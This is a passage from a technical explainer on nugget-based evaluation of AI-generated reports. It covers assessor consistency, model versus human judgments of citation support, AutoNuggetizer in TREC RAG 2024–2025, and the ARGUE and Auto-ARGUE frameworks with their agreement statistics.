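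They also objected to their own method because a pyramid represents an average user who may not exist, whereas one assessor's labels at least represent a real person's interests. As an alternative, they scored each answer separately under every assessor's labels and averaged the scores. The results correlated with the pyramid scores at 0.985 even on single questions, so the choice between the two methods hardly affects an evaluation. Neither method shows whether a report covers what a reader with unusual priorities needs.

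### Whether a text contains a nugget

The best evidence on matching comes from *Intra-assessor consistency in question answering* (Ruthven, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2007). The researchers had submitted two identical runs to a TREC 2006 task on complex questions, without realising that NIST's assessors would have to mark both. The runs contained 137 answers to 30 questions, and the same assessor marked both copies of each answer.

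The assessors found 86 nuggets in one copy and 89 in the other, but they judged 13% of the nuggets differently, finding them in one copy but not in the same words in the other. The totals were close because mistakes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

Ruthven and colleagues also calculated an overlap, the number of nuggets an assessor found both times divided by the number found at least once. It averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.95 across assessors. Assessors marked vital nuggets no more consistently than okay ones, but the type of question made a large difference. The overlap was 0.97 on questions about evidence that goods had moved from one place to another, but only 0.54 on questions about someone's position on an issue. There were only six questions of each type, but the researchers read the less consistent answers and found that the missed nuggets tended to be more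 abstract. A report on a policy dispute probably has more nuggets of that kind than a report on a company's finances.

*Deconstructing nuggets* (Lin and Zhang, 2007) used double marking from the same TREC task to simulate assessors' behaviour and estimate how much it makes scores vary. NIST's assessors also marked identical answers differently in TREC 2004. Voorhees reports that they did so even with list questions, which ask for items such as the countries where a comet was visible. Eight of 15 pairs of runs with identical lists got different average scores, and in the worst pair the assessors marked 7 of the 55 questions differently. NIST left the contradictory marks in place, partly because correcting them would have erased its evidence of how often assessors make mistakes.

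A single mistake by an assessor can change a score a great deal. With β = 3, if a key has two vital nuggets and a short answer contains both, an assessor who overlooks one lowers the answer's score from 1 to 0.53.

### Whether a source supports a sentence

Citation support seems easier to judge, because the assessor only has to compare a sentence with a passage. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of NIST's assessors with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 45 runs' answers to 36 questions. For each sentence, the assessor and the model read the first passage the sentence cited, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, and chose full, partial or no support.

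On 22 of the questions, the assessors worked from scratch, and their labels matched GPT-4o's for 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first, and the match rose to 72% of 4,165 pairs. The totals for each label imply a Cohen's kappa of about 0.33 from scratch and 0.57 with the model's label visible. Some of the rise may come from assessors accepting a label they would not have chosen, and the two sets of questions also differed. Assessors working from scratch were stricter than GPT-4o, choosing "no support" for 35% of pairs compared with the model's 18%.

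To find out who was right, Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 disagreements and had another person judge them from scratch.

| | Same label as NIST's assessor | Same label as GPT-4o | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor had worked from scratch | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| Assessor had seen GPT-4o's label | 37% | 52% | 11% |

On the pairs where GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, the new judge sided with GPT-4o more often than with the assessor. Kappa between the two people on these pairs was −0.03 for the questions marked from scratch and 0.07 for the others, about what chance would produce. These values understate how well people agree in general because they cover only disputed pairs. The from-scratch figures still put a rough upper limit on general agreement. GPT-4o matched the assessor on 56% of pairs, and the new judge sided with the assessor on 31% of the other 44%. If the new judge had also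 agreed with the assessor on all of the 56%, the two people would have matched on about 70% of all pairs.

One extra judge can't settle which labels were correct, and this judge also tended to choose "full support", doing so for half the disputed pairs. Still, some of the assessors' errors are clear. One answer included the claim that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages as 19, but the assessor chose "no support". In other cases the supporting words were in the middle or at the end of a passage, and the assessor apparently hadn't read that far.

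Assessors sometimes mistakenly chose "full support" for a passage that contained nothing about the claim, perhaps because they remembered the fact from elsewhere. GPT-4o was more likely to overlook the end of the sentence it was checking, or to give partial credit to a passage that only shared the sentence's topic.

### Why rankings survive these disagreements

Although GPT-4o and the assessors gave different labels to almost half the pairs when the assessors worked from scratch, tau between their rankings of the 45 runs was above 0.79. An invented example shows how this can happen. Two assessors score the answers of systems X and Y to five questions:

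| Question | X, assessor 1 | Y, assessor 1 | X, assessor 2 | Y, assessor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The two assessors' scores differ by at least 0.2 on every answer, and they disagree about which system did better on four of the five questions. Both still put X clearly ahead overall, because each scores some answers higher than the other does and some lower, so the differences nearly cancel. This takes some luck with five questions, but it is the normal result with the 50 to 75 questions of a TREC evaluation.

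Researchers had seen the same thing in document search, where assessors decide whether a document is relevant to a query. NIST ranked the runs from an earlier TREC using different combinations of three people's judgments on 48 topics. It acknowledged that judgments differ between people and that one person's judgments change over time, but saw no evidence that these differences affected comparisons between systems.

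Assessors' disagreements cancel out only when the systems' scores are far enough apart. In Dang and Lin's data, 64% of pairs of runs did not differ significantly, even with pyramid scoring.

It also depends on the assessors' quirks being unrelated to which system wrote the answer. If an assessor likes confident prose and one system always writes that way, adding questions will make the wrong result look more certain. Parry (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments*, suggests that a similar bias can build up as developers keep improving their systems against one fixed set of judgments and end up fitting the assessors' opinions.

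### Whether a claim is true

Judging truth is harder than judging citation support, because the assessor has to find the evidence as well as read it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested PhD-level specialists on claims from deep research reports in fields such as public health and control theory. The conditions favoured the specialists, who each proposed six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author and then, from the resulting reports, chose the three they felt most confident about. They also knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

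For the hidden tests, Huang and colleagues mixed ordinary claims with ones whose correct labels they already knew. They made the false claims by taking real sentences from reports and introducing the kinds of errors agents make, such as reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The true claims were narrow, cited statements that a model and then a person checked against the source. The test set had 143 hidden claims, 120 of them deliberately altered.

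Working alone, the specialists labelled 87 of the 143 claims correctly, or 60.8%. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have got 120 right, or 84%. The specialists made 56 mistakes, and since only 23 of the claims were true, they must have accepted at least 33 false ones. Their 39% error rate may not apply to ordinary reports, where false claims are less common. By the final labels, 27% of the unaltered test claims were unsupported. If specialists recognise true claims more reliably than they catch false ones, they would be more accurate overall on an ordinary report but would still accept some false claims.

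Huang and colleagues then gave the specialists an AI agent's verdict on each claim, with its evidence and reasoning, and asked them to revise their own label only if the agent had the better case. Accuracy rose to 80.4%. Converted from percentages to counts, the results for the hidden claims were:

| Specialist at first | Agent | Claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
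| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists rejected the agent's verdict in 19 of the 23 cases where they had been right and it was wrong, so they were not simply deferring to it. They accepted its correction in 32 of the 40 cases where they had been wrong and it was right. But they corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong.

Two more rounds with stronger agents raised accuracy to 85.3% and then 90.9%, though some of this improvement may have come simply from looking at the same claims again. Building the full set of 944 claims took more than 400 expert hours, or about 25 minutes per claim over all the rounds. The unaided first round took about two-thirds of the experts' time on the test claims.

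Huang and colleagues also had agents audit one another. A weaker agent auditing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. They concluded that an audit was limited by the evidence the two agents had already found, rather than by the auditor's skill in choosing between their verdicts.

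## Having a model write the list and mark the answers

Marking answers by hand is slow, so evaluators looked for ways to automate it almost as soon as TREC adopted nuggets. Early programs could do part of the marking, but people still had to supply the expected facts. Since 2024, evaluators at TREC have used language models for the whole process, and NIST's assessors have repeated parts of it by hand for comparison.

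### Counting shared words

*Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) introduced POURPRE, a program that counts shared words instead of judging meaning. A nugget's match score is the largest share of its words found in any one fragment of the answer. If the nugget is "A B C D" and the answer's fragments are "A", "B C D", "D" and "A D", the score is 3/4, because "B C D" contains three of the nugget's four words. Recall is the average match score of the vital nuggets.

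On the 54 runs of TREC 2003, POURPRE reversed the official order of 81 of the 1,431 pairs of runs. The official scores in those pairs differed by at most 0.061, which could have been due to chance. The method worked partly because most systems at the time copied text from documents, so the nugget's words tended to appear in the answer.

Counting matching words fails when an answer states a fact in different words, or uses the same words to say the opposite. One nugget about the Cassini space probe was "32 kilograms plutonium powered". An answer saying that the probe was not powered by 32 kilograms of plutonium would get full credit for it. POURPRE also needed an assessor to write the answer key and label the vital nuggets.

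Work on the pyramid method had similar limits. In *Automation of Summary Evaluation by the Pyramid Method* (2005), Harnly, Nenkova and colleagues automatically scored summaries against pyramids that people had built. Their program compared every run of consecutive words in a sentence with the content units, then chose the set of non-overlapping matches with the highest total similarity. Its average scores for six human summarisers correlated at 0.94 with scores from hand annotation. Six is a small sample, and *PEAK* (Yang, Passonneau and de Melo, 2016) points out that the absolute scores were far too low and that the program was poor at identifying which units a summary contained.

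PEAK was the first method to build the pyramid automatically as well. It splits the sentences of the human-written reference summaries into triples such as "energy / can be transferred / between objects", groups similar triples, and weights each group by the number of summaries that contributed to it. Yang and colleagues tested it on 20 student summaries for which two annotators had each built a pyramid. PEAK's scores correlated at 0.83 and 0.78 with the scores from the two hand-made pyramids, and those two sets of scores correlated at 0.89 with each other. On 22 machine summaries of one set of articles, PEAK's scores correlated at 0.71 with hand scoring. People still had to write the reference summaries, which is most of the work for a research question.

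### How AutoNuggetizer works

Pradeep and colleagues built AutoNuggetizer for the 2024 RAG track at TREC. It needs neither a hand-made key nor model summaries. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents a search system has found. The track had 301 queries from Bing search logs, such as "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast". Systems could write up to 400 words on each, drawing on 113 million web passages.

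AutoNuggetizer handles each query in four steps:

1. **Choosing passages.** Either a NIST assessor or UMBRELA, a tool that has a language model do the same job, grades the relevance of passages from the pool of search results. AutoNuggetizer keeps every passage with a grade of at least 1, meaning "related" to the query.
2. **Building the list.** GPT-4o starts with an empty list and reads the passages in batches of up to ten. After each batch it returns an updated list of at most 30 nuggets, each 1 to 12 words long, with the most important first. Its instructions are to avoid redundancy and to prefer interesting information.
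3. **Labelling importance.** GPT-4o labels the nuggets vital or okay, up to ten at a time. It has the query and the nuggets at this point, but not the passages. The program then keeps the top 20, which usually removes a few okay nuggets and occasionally some vital ones.
4. **Marking answers.** GPT-4o gets the query, one system's answer and up to ten nuggets. It labels each nugget as fully supported, partially supported or not supported by the answer, without explaining its choice.

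"Support" here means only that the answer contains the nugget, not that the answer's citations are sound or its other statements are true.

The main score is strict vital recall:

strict vital recall = (vital nuggets that the answer fully supports) / (all vital nuggets)

The score gives no credit for partial support or for "okay" nuggets. Unlike scores in the older TREC evaluations, it has no length allowance. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* shows that longer answers generally scored higher, although scores also varied widely among answers of the same length.

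Other researchers have since varied the design. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), for example, generates nuggets in the form of questions with answers.

### One answer marked twice

*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results* includes two complete sets of marks for one answer to the query about African rulers and the triangle trade. In the fully automatic version, GPT-4o wrote a list of 15 nuggets, nine of them vital. GPT-4o then marked four of the nine as fully supported, three as partially supported and two as unsupported, so strict vital recall was 4/9, or 0.44. In the other version, a NIST assessor edited a list that GPT-4o had drafted, then marked the answer by hand. The edited list had 18 nuggets, six of them vital, and the assessor found only one of the six in the answer, so strict vital recall was 1/6, or 0.17.

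Part of the difference comes from the marking. Both lists have the vital nugget that African rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. The answer says that rulers took captives to the coast, but doesn't mention forts. GPT-4o marked this nugget as fully supported, while the assessor marked it as not supported. GPT-4o was stricter about firearms. The answer includes guns among the goods that rulers received, and the assessor marked the firearms nugget as fully supported, while GPT-4o marked a nearly identical one as only partially supported.

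The rest of the difference comes from the lists. The same report prints the edited list for this query beside an automatic one, which was made from passages that NIST's assessors had judged relevant. Three of the 11 vital nuggets on the automatic list make almost the same point, despite the instruction to avoid redundancy: the rulers' involvement was "crucial" for the trade, their cooperation "enabled" it on a large scale, and their complicity was "essential" for its scale. An answer that made this point once could get credit for three vital nuggets. The edited list has only one of the three. It also splits the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors into three nuggets, all labelled okay, where GPT-4o had one vital nugget. Three facts that GPT-4o had labelled okay, including the one about slave forts, are vital on the edited list.

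### What the 2024 comparison found

NIST's assessors marked the answers of 45 runs by hand, without seeing the model's marks. For 20 queries, they wrote the nugget lists from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per query. For each of another 36, they edited a list of 30 unlabelled nuggets drafted by GPT-4o, adding, deleting and combining nuggets while consulting the relevant passages. This took about an hour per query.

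Pradeep and colleagues' first results covered 21 of the 36 queries with edited lists. For those 21, Kendall's tau between the fully automatic ranking of the runs and the assessors' ranking was 0.78. With all 36, it rose to 0.89, but the average tau for single queries fell from 0.52 to 0.49.

Agreement was lower for the 20 queries whose lists assessors wrote from scratch, with a run-level tau of 0.73. Some of the drop is due to the smaller number of queries, because tau for a subset of 20 queries with edited lists was 0.83. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the drafts may also have anchored the assessors who edited them. If so, part of the agreement on the other 36 queries arises because the edited lists stayed close to GPT-4o's drafts.

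Pradeep and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark the answers against the assessors' edited lists, so only the marking was automatic. The average tau for single queries rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means the two methods put about 83% of pairs of runs in the same order on a typical query, up from about 75%. The comparison favours the automatic marks because both sides use the same list, so any fact missing from it is missing from both scores. Not all of the gain comes from editing, because the fully automatic version used passages that UMBRELA had chosen, while the edited lists came from passages that assessors had judged.

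On the edited lists, the marks break down as follows:

| | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |

Pradeep and colleagues found that GPT-4o marked more strictly than the assessors. The difference was mostly in where each drew the line between full and partial support. If partial support counts as half, the assessors' marks average 0.39 and GPT-4o's 0.37. Strict vital recall counts partial support as zero, so it exaggerates the difference.

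Assessors and GPT-4o agreed that 23.8% of the nuggets were fully supported. The assessors agreed with about seven in eight of GPT-4o's full marks, but GPT-4o gave full marks to only two-thirds of the nuggets the assessors marked as fully supported. In 2024, a full mark from GPT-4o was therefore fairly good evidence that an assessor would find the fact in the answer, but a missing full mark was much weaker evidence that the fact was absent.

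The study doesn't show how much of this disagreement is specific to the model, because only one assessor marked each answer. Pradeep and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much two assessors would have disagreed.

### Four versions in 2025

The next year's track used queries closer to what people ask research agents. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes 105 queries, called narratives, of two or three sentences each. One is about how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, cultural influence and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. The organisers generated the narratives automatically from clusters of related search queries. Answers were still limited to 400 words, far shorter than the reports of commercial research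 agents. NIST's assessors judged 22 narratives, which they chose by personal preference.

The organisers also changed how AutoNuggetizer made its lists. Four models each proposed nuggets: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking 32B. GPT-4.1 then merged the proposals and removed duplicates, and it also did the automatic marking. Using several models should make the list less likely to lack a fact because one model missed it, although Upadhyay and colleagues do not report a comparison with a single model.

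They scored the answers in four ways, which differ in how much of the work people did. The table gives strict vital recall for one run, LAS-agentic-RAG-agent from the group ncsu-las, and the average, calculated from the published scores, for all 20 runs that assessors marked by hand.

| Who judged the passages | Who made the list | Who marked the answers | LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | Average of 20 runs |
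|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Models, then assessors | Assessors | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Assessors | Models, then assessors | GPT-4.1 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Assessors | Models | GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Models | Models | GPT-4.1 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

In the top row, which Upadhyay and colleagues call fully manual, the assessors edited lists that models had drafted. None of the four versions uses a list that a person wrote from scratch, so the 2025 results can't show how much the drafts influenced the assessors.

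### How lenient the automatic marking was

The top two rows use the same edited lists, so the rise from 0.37 to 0.50 comes entirely from the marking. If every narrative had the same number of vital nuggets, the assessors chose partial or no support for at least a quarter of the vital nuggets that GPT-4.1 marked as fully supported in this run's answers. All 20 runs scored higher when GPT-4.1 did the marking, with increases from 0.03 to 0.16 and an average of 0.09.

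The runs did not all gain equally, so their order changed. A second run from the same group, LAS-agentic-RAG-selector, gained the full 0.16, from 0.30 to 0.46, and overtook uema2lab_B4, which went from 0.33 to 0.43. Kun-Third, which the assessors had scored highest, fell behind LAS-agentic-RAG-agent.

Some of the gap may come from mistakes by the assessors, which also caused some of the disputed labels in the 2024 study of citation support. Upadhyay and colleagues do not report having a new judge re-mark the 2025 answers, so it is unclear how many of the extra full marks are wrong.

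The leniency reversed the pattern from 2024, when automatic marking was stricter than marking by hand. Between the two years, the marking model changed from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the queries became longer and the nuggets came from different models. The published results don't separate the effects of these changes. A cutoff such as "accept any report with a coverage of at least 0.45" would therefore have been too harsh in 2024 and too generous the next year. An evaluator who wants to use a cutoff has to mark a sample by hand first, and do it again whenever the model, the instructions or the kind of question changes.

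A second measure in the 2025 track was even more sensitive to generous marking. Organisers divided each narrative into subtopics, such as "athlete compensation issues", and linked every nugget to one of them. An answer covers a subtopic if it fully supports at least one of the subtopic's nuggets, so one mistaken full mark is enough. If a subtopic has three nuggets, none of which is in the answer, and the model has a 10% chance of wrongly giving each a full mark, the subtopic has a 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, chance of counting as covered. LAS-agentic-RAG-agent covered 65% of subtopics by the assessors' marks and 80% by GPT-4.1's marks on the same lists.

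### Why automatic relevance judgments reduced agreement

Upadhyay and colleagues found that strict vital recall scores agreed most closely with the assessors' scores when only the marking was automatic. Agreement was lower when models also made the final list, and lowest when they judged the relevance of the passages too.

Every later step depends on which passages are selected first. If the relevance judge rejects the only passage that mentions veloprine's liver injuries, the injuries will not be on the list, and a report that omits them will lose no marks. If the judge accepts many passages only loosely related to the question, their facts will compete for the limited places on the list, and some may be labelled vital. Accurate marking cannot correct either mistake, because the marker checks only for facts on the list.

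Models did not do this job well in a separate task of the same track, where participants and organisers had them grade passages from 0 to 4 by how many subtopics each covered. The best run matched the assessors' grade on 34% of passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21. These figures overstate the problem for AutoNuggetizer, which only needs to know whether a passage's grade is above 0. Giving a passage a 2 instead of a 4 doesn't change which passages it reads.

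The errors seem to be mostly in the scores for single narratives. The assessors' average scores, rounded to two decimal places, differ for 188 of the 190 pairs among the 20 runs. Automatic marking reverses the order of 14 of these pairs when the lists are edited and 19 when they are not, and the fully automatic version reverses 15. With so few runs, these counts are too close to show that any of the three methods ranks systems better than the others. Automating the relevance judgments therefore makes little difference to a developer who only wants to know which system is better on average, but it may matter a lot to someone who wants to know what is missing from one answer.

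The fully automatic score for LAS-agentic-RAG-agent, 0.41, is closer to the assessors' 0.37 than either partly automatic score is, but this doesn't show that the fully automatic method is more accurate. Generous marking and unedited lists raised the score, while replacing the assessors' relevance judgments lowered it by 0.12, which happened to cancel most of the increase.

### Where a person's time does most good

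The best use of an assessor's time depends on how many answers there are to mark. In the 2024 track, editing a list took about an hour per query, but all 45 runs shared that list, so the editing came to 80 seconds per answer. A typical edited list had 14 nuggets, so marking 45 answers by hand meant about 630 decisions per query. An evaluator comparing many systems does best to have people judge the passages and edit the list, and have a model mark the answers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for long reports, with human-curated nuggets. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) recommends this division of work because experts still decide what a good answer must contain. The experts can also list what an answer should not include, and the model records its evidence for each mark.

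The fully automatic version may be enough for an evaluator who needs only a ranking and has many questions. In 2024 the organisers used it to score every submitted run on all 301 queries for only the cost of running the model.

Someone checking a single report has only about 14 nuggets to look for, which takes less than half an hour by hand at two minutes each. Marking by hand also avoids the model's marking error, which averaged 0.09 in 2025 and can't average out when there is only one report. A model can speed up the work by quoting the sentence that seems to contain each nugget, so the reader only has to compare the two. AutoNuggetizer's marking step returns only labels, so anyone using it this way would have to change its instructions. The vital nuggets that the model marks as present deserve the closest attention, because a false "present" hides an omission.

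Making the list is harder for this reader. Every edited list in the TREC comparisons came from passages that assessors had already judged, so the results don't show how well editing works when a model has chosen the passages. If the reader builds the list from the sources the agent cited, the list will contain only facts the agent had already found, and the report's coverage will look better than it is. Asking the same agent for a list carries a similar risk. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that writes its own nuggets and sometimes guesses the evaluator's exactly. A separate search, preferably with a different model, gives a better starting point. If a specialist has only ten minutes, the most useful question to ask them is what the draft list leaves out.

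## Scoring coverage and citations together

AutoNuggetizer gives an answer credit for an expected fact even if the answer cites no source for it or cites the wrong one. Readers who rely on a report need both the fact and a source that supports it. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework called ARGUE (Automated Report Generation Under Evaluation), which gives a report credit for an expected fact only if the sentence stating it cites a document that supports it.

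### The request and its answer key

An ARGUE evaluation starts with a report request, which is much more detailed than a search query. It includes a problem statement describing what the report must contain and a user story about the requester and the intended readers. It can also list what the requester already knows and constraints such as a length limit. In one request from 2025, an archaeologist leading an expedition wants theories about how the Incas built Machu Picchu. A tourist with the same question would need a different report, so an assessor would write a different answer key.

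Reports may cite only documents from a fixed collection. This lets evaluators compare systems fairly and find out what a report could have included. ARGUE assumes that the documents are truthful.

Each nugget is a question with a list of acceptable answers, and the assessor ties every answer to the documents that contain it. In Mayfield and colleagues' example, a Hollywood reporter wants to know when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each held the record for highest-grossing film, and how the studios drew audiences back. The answer key has five questions. For the date when *Avengers: Endgame* took the record, the acceptable answers are 2019, July 2019, 20 July 2019 and 21 July 2019.

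When a nugget is written as a statement, such as "*Avengers: Endgame* took the record in July 2019", the marker has to decide whether "2019" is precise enough. The list of answers settles that in advance. It also helps the marker reject wrong details. If the list contained only "June", a marker couldn't tell the correct 26 June from an incorrect 12 June. A question can also have no answers, in which case a report earns credit by stating that the collection doesn't contain the information.

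Tying answers to a list of documents is a problem on the open web, because an agent may find the right answer on a page that isn't on the list. Someone then has to read the page and add it before the report can get credit.

Mayfield and colleagues want people to write the answer key, so that systems don't score well merely by resembling a model's output. They also treat nuggets as opinions about what matters, so a well-cited sentence that matches no nugget doesn't lower a report's score, because another reader might have wanted it.

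### Judging each sentence

The framework has eight yes-or-no questions, but a single sentence meets only a few of them. For a sentence with a citation, the assessor or judge model asks:

1. Does the cited document support the sentence? If not, the sentence counts against the report.
2. If it does, does the sentence give an acceptable answer to a nugget question? If so, it counts in the report's favour and the report has covered that nugget. If not, the marker leaves it out of the score.

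When a sentence has no citation, the marker decides whether it needs one. The marker ignores introductions, restatements of the request and summaries of cited sentences, since these don't need citations. A claim that needs a citation and lacks one counts against the report the first time it appears.

In the veloprine passage, the sentence about the 412 adults earns credit for both citations and coverage. The trial registry supports the sentence, and the answer key lists 412 as the answer to a question about the trial's size.

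The sentence about the drug's approval fails the first check because the press release it cites announces only the application. The date is right and is in the key, but the report gets no credit for it, so coverage of the specialist's four facts falls from 3/4 to 2/4.

If the passage also contained the uncited sentence "Patients tolerated the drug well", that sentence would count against the report because it needs a source. A closing sentence that only repeated the trial's size and the blood-pressure result would not affect the score.

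The sentence with the wrong blood-pressure figure would still pass, because it cites an article that printed nine points and ARGUE treats that article as truthful. If the assessor built the answer key from the same article, the wrong figure would even count as an acceptable answer. Catching the error requires a separate check of factual precision.

The marker then calculates two scores:

- precision = (sentences that earned credit) / (sentences that earned credit + sentences that counted against the report)
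- recall = (nuggets covered) / (all nuggets in the key)

ARGUE's precision measures citation support, and its recall measures coverage with the citation requirement added. Mayfield and colleagues mark a 16-sentence report on the two films. Five sentences earn credit and none counts against it, so precision is 5/5, or 1.0. Three of those sentences answer the same question, about the re-release of *Avatar* in China, so the report answers only three of the five questions. No sentence gives the year *Avatar* first took the record or the year it regained it. Recall is therefore 3/5, or 0.6. The perfect precision score is based on fewer than a third of the sentences, because the marker left out the other 11.

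### The first trial with human assessors

NIST's assessors first used the framework in 2024, for English reports based on Chinese, Persian or Russian news. According to *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025), an assessor wrote an example report for each request and drew about 14 questions from it. After the systems submitted their reports, assessors read the documents cited in them and the documents already judged relevant, and added any new answers they found.

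Reading the cited documents was important. Across the three languages, assessors found nugget answers in 1,802 documents, 1,106 of which had been judged not relevant for the track's search task. A document can be a poor match for a topic overall and still contain a fact the report needs.

The trial also provides a rare estimate of how incomplete a hand-made key is. When a sentence in a report matched no question in the key, the assessor could mark it as containing a crucial fact that the key should have included. The average number of such facts with sound citations per report was 1.57 for Chinese, 1.89 for Persian and 0.55 for Russian. The assessors had left out facts that they considered crucial once they saw them.

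The best runs scored close to 0.9 on ARGUE's precision measure, but none reached 0.5 on coverage. Systems were much better at backing up what they wrote than at finding everything the requester wanted.

### Auto-ARGUE

*Auto-ARGUE* (Walden, Mason and colleagues, 2025) implements the framework in software. A judge model answers the questions that require reading, such as whether a document supports a sentence. The program looks up the rest, such as whether the sentence has a citation. Auto-ARGUE still needs an answer key, which people supplied in the main tests.

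The key can specify whether a report must give every listed answer or only one. For example, a report would need to name all the films for "Which films held the record?", but any acceptable date would do for "When did *Avatar* first take the record?". Weighted recall counts vital nuggets as 1 and okay nuggets as 0.5. The software also calculates F1, which weights precision and recall equally.

Auto-ARGUE defines precision more simply than the original, as the share of sentences whose citations all support them. If uncited sentences count as unsupported, the report on the two films would score 7/16, or 0.44, instead of 1.0. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

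Walden and colleagues tested the software on the 51 runs from 2024, using Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. They found good agreement with the assessors' rankings. *DoGMaTiQ* reports a Kendall's tau of 0.63 from a repeat of the coverage experiment, compared with 0.73 originally. It attributes the drop to random variation in the model's output and to stricter later versions of the software. An evaluator comparing scores from different months needs to use the same version throughout.

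### Four phases of assessment in 2025

The successor to the 2024 track, called RAGTIME, used four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* describes 61 report-writing runs and 34 requests that NIST's assessors marked. Systems answered each request twice, once in up to 2,000 characters (about 330 words) and once in up to 10,000 (about 1,700 words). The assessment of the short reports had four phases:

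1. Assessors graded documents that the reports cited or the search systems returned. They highlighted each useful fact when they first came across it and translated it into English.
2. Assessors chose the main questions that a good report should answer for this particular requester. They picked the facts that addressed those questions and rewrote them as questions with answers.
3. Assessors compared each sentence with each document it cited and chose full, partial or no support.
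4. Assessors marked which nuggets each sentence contained. Of 24,399 sentences, 9,485 contained at least one.

Because of the translations in the first phase, one person could decide what belonged in the key without reading all four languages.

A dry run earlier in the year shows how much the second phase matters. Assessors stopped after highlighting passages, and language models turned the passages into nugget questions. This produced an average of 146.1 questions per request, compared with 16.0 in the main evaluation, where people chose the questions. The requests were different, but the gap is far too large for that to explain much of it.

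The short reports typically had about 12 sentences. If each sentence contained one different nugget, a report would cover 75% of a 16-question key but only 8% of a 146-question key. The longer key is also a poor measure of whether the writer chose well, because any 12 nuggets from it would earn the same score, whether or not they were the ones the archaeologist needed.

### The missing citation judgments

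The third phase called for 25,032 judgments, but an error in distributing the work left 7,961 of them (32%) undone. The organisers used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to make the missing judgments. On 1,000 pairs that assessors had already judged, its precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814. The organisers say their own agreement with the assessors was similar on a small sample they checked.

To see how much the missing labels mattered, they recalculated the scores with every missing judgment counted as "not supported", then with every one counted as "supported". The first ranking on citation support was close to the one with GPT-5 Mini's labels (tau of 0.91), but for the second, tau fell to 0.48. GPT-5 Mini must therefore have rejected most of the sentences it was given.

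The test on 1,000 pairs doesn't explain why. Precision and recall were almost equal, which normally means a judge uses the "supported" label about as often as people do. The unlabeled pairs may have contained more bad citations, or the model may have judged them more strictly. Coverage depended less on the missing labels, with taus of 0.998 and 0.82.

Another rule lowered the scores for citation support. If a sentence cited several documents, each had to support the whole sentence alone. A sentence that takes a price from one document and a date from another fails, even if both facts are correct. If each citation independently has an 80% chance of passing, a sentence with three citations passes only 51% of the time. Research reports often combine sources within a sentence, so a low score under this rule doesn't necessarily mean that the claims lack evidence.

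### How Auto-ARGUE compared with the assessors

The organisers also ran Auto-ARGUE on the short reports, with a Llama 3 70B model as the judge and the human-written questions as the key. The table shows how well its scores agreed with the assessors' scores, which include labels that GPT-5 Mini filled in.

| | Tau between rankings of runs | Pairs of runs in the same order, ignoring ties | Pearson correlation on single requests |
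|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.549 | 77% | 0.604 |
| Citation support | 0.663 | 83% | 0.440 |
| F1 | 0.622 | 81% | 0.607 |

Citation support had the best agreement when ranking runs but the worst on single requests, so the automatic score is a poor guide to whether a particular report cites its sources properly.

Weak runs make the agreement on rankings look better than it is. One team submitted ten runs with human coverage scores of 0.024 or less, and almost any method would rank those near the bottom. Among the ten runs with the highest human coverage, the published automatic and human scores put 23 of the 45 pairs in the same order and 22 in the opposite order, for a tau of 0.02. The human scores of these runs range only from 0.183 to 0.232, so some of the disagreement is probably chance. Even so, automatic coverage did not help distinguish among the best systems. *DoGMaTiQ* cites a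 similar result from Clarke and Dietz, who found that a tau of 0.89 across 75 systems fell to 0.51 among the top 20.

The two methods also gave very different scores. For coverage, the run extractive_rag scored 0.498 from Auto-ARGUE and 0.227 from the assessors. For citation support, it scored 0.771 from Auto-ARGUE and 0.550 from the assessors.

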